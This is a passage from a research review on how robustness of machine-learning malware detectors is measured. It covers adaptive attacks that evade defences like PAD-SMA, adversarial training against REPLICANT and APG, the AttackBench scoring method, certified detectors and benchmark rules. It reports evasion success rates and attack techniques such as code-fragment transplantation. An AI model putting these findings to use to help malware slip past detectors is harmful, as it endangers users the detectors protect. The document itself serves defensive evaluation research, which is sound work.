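A suite that attacked only the malware detector would have made PAD-SMA look almost impossible to evade. PAD-SMA still does best under the adaptive attack, but its lead over DNN+ shrinks from 58 percentage points to about five, unless the attack is limited to changing a few features.

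A well-tuned standard suite would have found most of this weakness, though, provided it attacked both detectors together. In an earlier evaluation, none of 15 gradient attacks evaded PAD-SMA more than 16.55% of the time. In the new tests, a version of PGD reached 79.9% after careful tuning and with 10,000 steps per app. Mimicry, an older attack that makes malware resemble benign samples and uses no gradients, reached 67.2%. If the conditions of the two evaluations were similar, most of the rise came from better use of standard methods, and σ-binary added the last 15 points.

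Even the last step of an attack can affect its success rate. The Carlini–Wagner attack produces fractional feature values, which then have to be rounded to 0 or 1. Against PAD-SMA, the attack succeeded 36.8% of the time with a new method that rounds one feature at a time, starting with the largest change, and stops once the sample evades detection. It succeeded 8.3% of the time with the better of two older rounding methods.

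The experiments altered feature vectors and did not build any apps, so these rates may overstate what an attacker could do to PAD-SMA in practice. PAD-SMA would also be hard to deploy as tested, because it flags a tenth of benign apps, compared with 3.1% for the undefended network. Lowering its false positive rate would probably make it easier to evade.

### Training a detector against one attack

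Developers can openly fit a detector to a suite by training it on the suite's attacks. *REPLICANT* measures how far the resulting protection extends to other attacks. In each of 15 rounds, the researchers attacked an Android detector, added the samples that evaded it to the training data, and retrained it. They did this separately with a white-box version of REPLICANT and with APG, Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy transplantation attack, then tested the hardened detectors against both attacks.

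| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
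| Mean of all seven detectors | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

REPLICANT evaded the APG-trained random forest and DRMD 77% and 86% of the time, although a benchmark that used only APG would have rated both as fairly robust. On average, REPLICANT succeeded more than six times as often against detectors trained on APG as against those trained on REPLICANT. Training on REPLICANT kept the mean success rate of each attack below 17%, though APG still evaded HCC about half the time.

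*REPLICANT* attributes the difference to the variety of the samples. APG always adds the fragment that looks best, so it keeps producing similar samples, while a learning attack tries many combinations as it trains. This explanation is plausible, but the two attacks may also have supplied different numbers of training samples. The better protection also came with a lower F1 score. In the first month of test data, the mean F1 score was 80.4% for the original detectors, 77.3% after training on APG and 74.8% after training on REPLICANT.

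The protection also depended heavily on which code fragments were used to train a detector. In another test, the researchers trained detectors with half of the fragments. REPLICANT evaded these detectors 8.7% of the time when it had the same half and 91.3% of the time when it had all of them. The additional fragments were the same kind of change, code taken from benign apps, so an attacker who copies code from other apps could probably evade the detectors too.

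An attack that stays fixed while the detector improves can make the detector look better than it is. In *REPLICANT*, white-box attack policies that were trained once and left unchanged evaded the hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% in the main test, though the comparison is rough because the tests cover different periods. *REPLICANT* also uses unchanged policies to show that monthly retraining on new apps and adversarial examples keeps the attack success rate at 0.6%. A policy trained against the updated detector might succeed much more often.

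### Four errors in judging adversarial training

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) used a framework called Rubik to train more than 1,000 Android malware detectors and find out when adversarial training works. They trained one neural network, which used DREBIN's features, on PK-Greedy, a white-box attack based on APG. It gained 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. The same kind of network trained on JSMA, a feature-space attack whose vectors need not match any app, gained 59.3% against PK-Greedy and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

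By contrast, Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) had found earlier, in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, that retraining Android detectors on feature-space attacks gave little or no protection against attacks that edit real apps, while retraining on one attack that edits real apps sometimes protected against others. The two studies used different attacks and training methods, and Bostani and colleagues' results also depended on the feature space. With RAMDA's 379 features, a neural network trained on EvadeDroid gained about 85% against both EvadeDroid and PK-Greedy. Neither kind of training example is reliably better, so a test has to include attacks that the developers did not train on.

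Bostani and colleagues identify four errors in how researchers evaluate adversarial training. The first is to report robust accuracy without saying how robust the detector was to begin with. They propose measuring the improvement relative to the room for improvement:

relative gain = (robust accuracy after − robust accuracy before) ÷ (100 − robust accuracy before)

A detector that improves from 60% to 80% has a relative gain of 50%, and one that improves from 10% to 60% has a relative gain of 56%. By this measure, training helped the second detector slightly more, but a buyer should still prefer the first, which ends at 80%. Relative gain is useful for comparing training methods but misleading for ranking detectors.

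A white-box attack is also not necessarily the worst case. Many networks trained on PGD were less robust to EvadeDroid, which has no access to the model's internals, than to PK-Greedy, which does. If both attacks could make the same changes and searched them perfectly, the one with more access would always do at least as well. But they can make different changes, so Bostani and colleagues recommend testing with both kinds of access. They also warn against treating an altered app as realistic just because it works, since a defender may be able to remove the additions before classification.

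The remaining error is to trust averages over repeated runs. They argue that repetition is too slow for very large studies and leaves some randomness, so researchers should fix the random seeds instead. This advice is harder to accept, because a fixed seed lets someone else reproduce the result but doesn't show whether another seed would have reversed it. It would be safer to repeat at least the closest comparisons with several seeds, as *REPLICANT* does.

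### Benchmarking the attacks

A robustness test can also go wrong because the attack has a bug or a poor setting. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on image classifiers. It allowed each implementation 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting passes that compute scores as well as those that compute gradients, and recorded the smallest successful change each one found.

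For each model and attack, they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measure the area A under the curve. A good attack finds small changes, so accuracy falls quickly and the area is small. Cinà and colleagues then construct an ideal attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful change from any implementation. If ρ is the model's accuracy without an attack and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack reduces accuracy to zero, then

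optimality = (ρε₀ − A) ÷ (ρε₀ − A_ideal)

Suppose ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10 and the ideal attack leaves an area of 3. An attack that leaves an area of 4.5 has an optimality of (9 − 4.5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.75. A score of 1 means the attack matched the best known result on every image, and 0 means it never succeeded within ε₀. The final ranking averages the scores over several models.

The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. APGD is the improved version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the total change across all pixels, its original code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version started from five random points instead of one and used up its allowed passes, so it would probably have done better with more. With no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on 98.8% of images, so a success rate measured that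 way would have hidden the problem.

The original code isn't always the best, either. In one ImageNet test, it scored 36.2%, while another library's version scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy loss, and the other version used the loss that doesn't change when a model's outputs are rescaled. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a later summary by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, advises researchers to check library attacks before relying on them.

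The optimality score does not transfer directly to problem-space attacks, although Cinà, Rony and colleagues expect their method to be easy to adapt to malware detection. The score needs a common measure of the size of a change, which malware researchers lack. The comparison is also fair only if all the attacks are allowed to make the same changes. Otherwise, the attack with the widest range of permitted changes would define the ideal, and the others would score lower because of their limits, however well they searched. An edit that breaks a program could be recorded as the smallest successful change unless someone tested every such sample. And if some malware has no working variant that evades the detector, accuracy never reaches zero, so ε₀ does not exist.

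A version for malware could avoid these problems by fixing the capability set and plotting robust accuracy against the number of queries, up to an agreed limit. It would count only samples that still work. The result would measure, across a range of query budgets, how well an attack searches for changes, which *REPLICANT* was designed to compare.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no attack of a certain kind can change a detector's verdict. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines the kind by a set of transformations, M, that the attacker can apply any number of times. With f for the detector's score and τ for its threshold, the detector is robust if, for every program P and every program P′ that M can produce from it,

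f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ

The guarantee holds however the attacker searches, so nobody needs to design an adaptive attack within M. Readers can easily compare two detectors with certificates for the same M if they can see both detectors' detection and false positive rates.

A monotonic detector meets this definition if no transformation in M can lower any feature. Suitable features are difficult to find. Proportions don't work, for example, because adding text lowers the share of any character that the new text lacks. The paper's hand-picked set contains only 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections in a file.

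Substitutions are also a problem, because an attacker who can replace a call to CreateFile with a call to an equivalent function can lower the count for CreateFile. A feature that adds the two functions' counts would stay the same, but the defender has to know about the substitution to build it. ERDALT, a second method in the paper, learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its guarantee holds only if training covers every effect that the attacker's transformations can have on the features.

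Other certificates rely on voting. Suppose a detector divides a file into 20 blocks, classifies each block separately and accepts the majority verdict. If 16 blocks are classified as malicious and the attacker overwrites a run of bytes that touches at most two blocks, at least 14 will still be classified as malicious, whatever the new bytes are. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who alters six blocks, or one who inserts bytes and so shifts the rest of the file into different blocks.

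Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply voting to vectors of 2,381 features. They make 50 randomised copies of each vector, setting a fifth of the feature groups in each copy to zero and adding noise to some of the remaining features. The detector classifies every copy and takes a majority vote. Giri and colleagues use the share of votes to calculate a distance in the feature space within which the verdict should not change.

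The detector is tested on programs that a metamorphic engine has rewritten without changing what they do. But the certificate covers distances between vectors, and a harmless rewrite can move a program a long way in the feature space, so a defender can't tell from the certificate which rewrites stay within the limit. The number of copies also limits the evidence. At 95% confidence, even a unanimous vote of 50 copies shows only that at least about 93% of all possible copies would get the same label. And since each feature group remains in 80% of the copies, the vote alone can't guarantee the verdict against an arbitrary change to even one group, so the guarantee also has to depend on the size of the change.

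A certificate therefore settles whether a better search would find a successful attack using the permitted changes, but not which changes should be permitted. Certified detectors can also do worse than uncertified ones against attacks the proof doesn't cover. This may have happened in EXE-Bench, where most of the certifiable variants of MalConv and BBDnn scored below the originals.

### A minimum suite and a required adaptive attack

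RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders alongside its fixed suite. A malware benchmark could go further and require an adaptive attack on every detector submitted. This rule would have revealed PAD-SMA's weakness, provided that the attack targeted both of its detectors. A fixed suite with two different search methods would have been enough to reveal the weakness of the APG-trained random forest.

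The compromise would work less well against an attacker with new code fragments. If the rules restricted the adaptive attack to the suite's capability set, a detector could pass both tests with an attack success rate of about 9% and still fail against an attacker with twice as many fragments. The adaptive attacker should therefore be allowed to make changes outside that set, as long as the altered programs still work. The benchmark would have to report that result separately, because the other detectors have not faced the same changes.

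Requiring an adaptive attack does not ensure that the attack is strong, either. Nearly all of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke would have met such a requirement. A benchmark could ask people other than the developers to design the attack and to report their failed attempts as well as the successful one. It could also reject any adaptive attack that does worse than the fixed suite with the same permitted changes. That check would catch careless work, but an attack can do better than a weak suite and still be far from the best possible.

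Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare across detectors when the attackers put in unequal effort. Suppose the fixed suite evades each of two detectors 20% of the time. A specialist then spends a month attacking the first and raises the success rate to 60%, while a student spends an afternoon on the second and reaches 30%. The second detector now appears more robust, but possibly only because its attacker had less skill and time. The suite's results are the fairer basis for comparing the two, although the adaptive attacks show that both are weaker than those results indicated.

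Successful adaptive attacks could also improve the suite. If the specialist's method applies to other detectors, the maintainers can include it in the next version. They would then have to retest the older detectors, or a detector could rank higher just because it entered before the attack existed.
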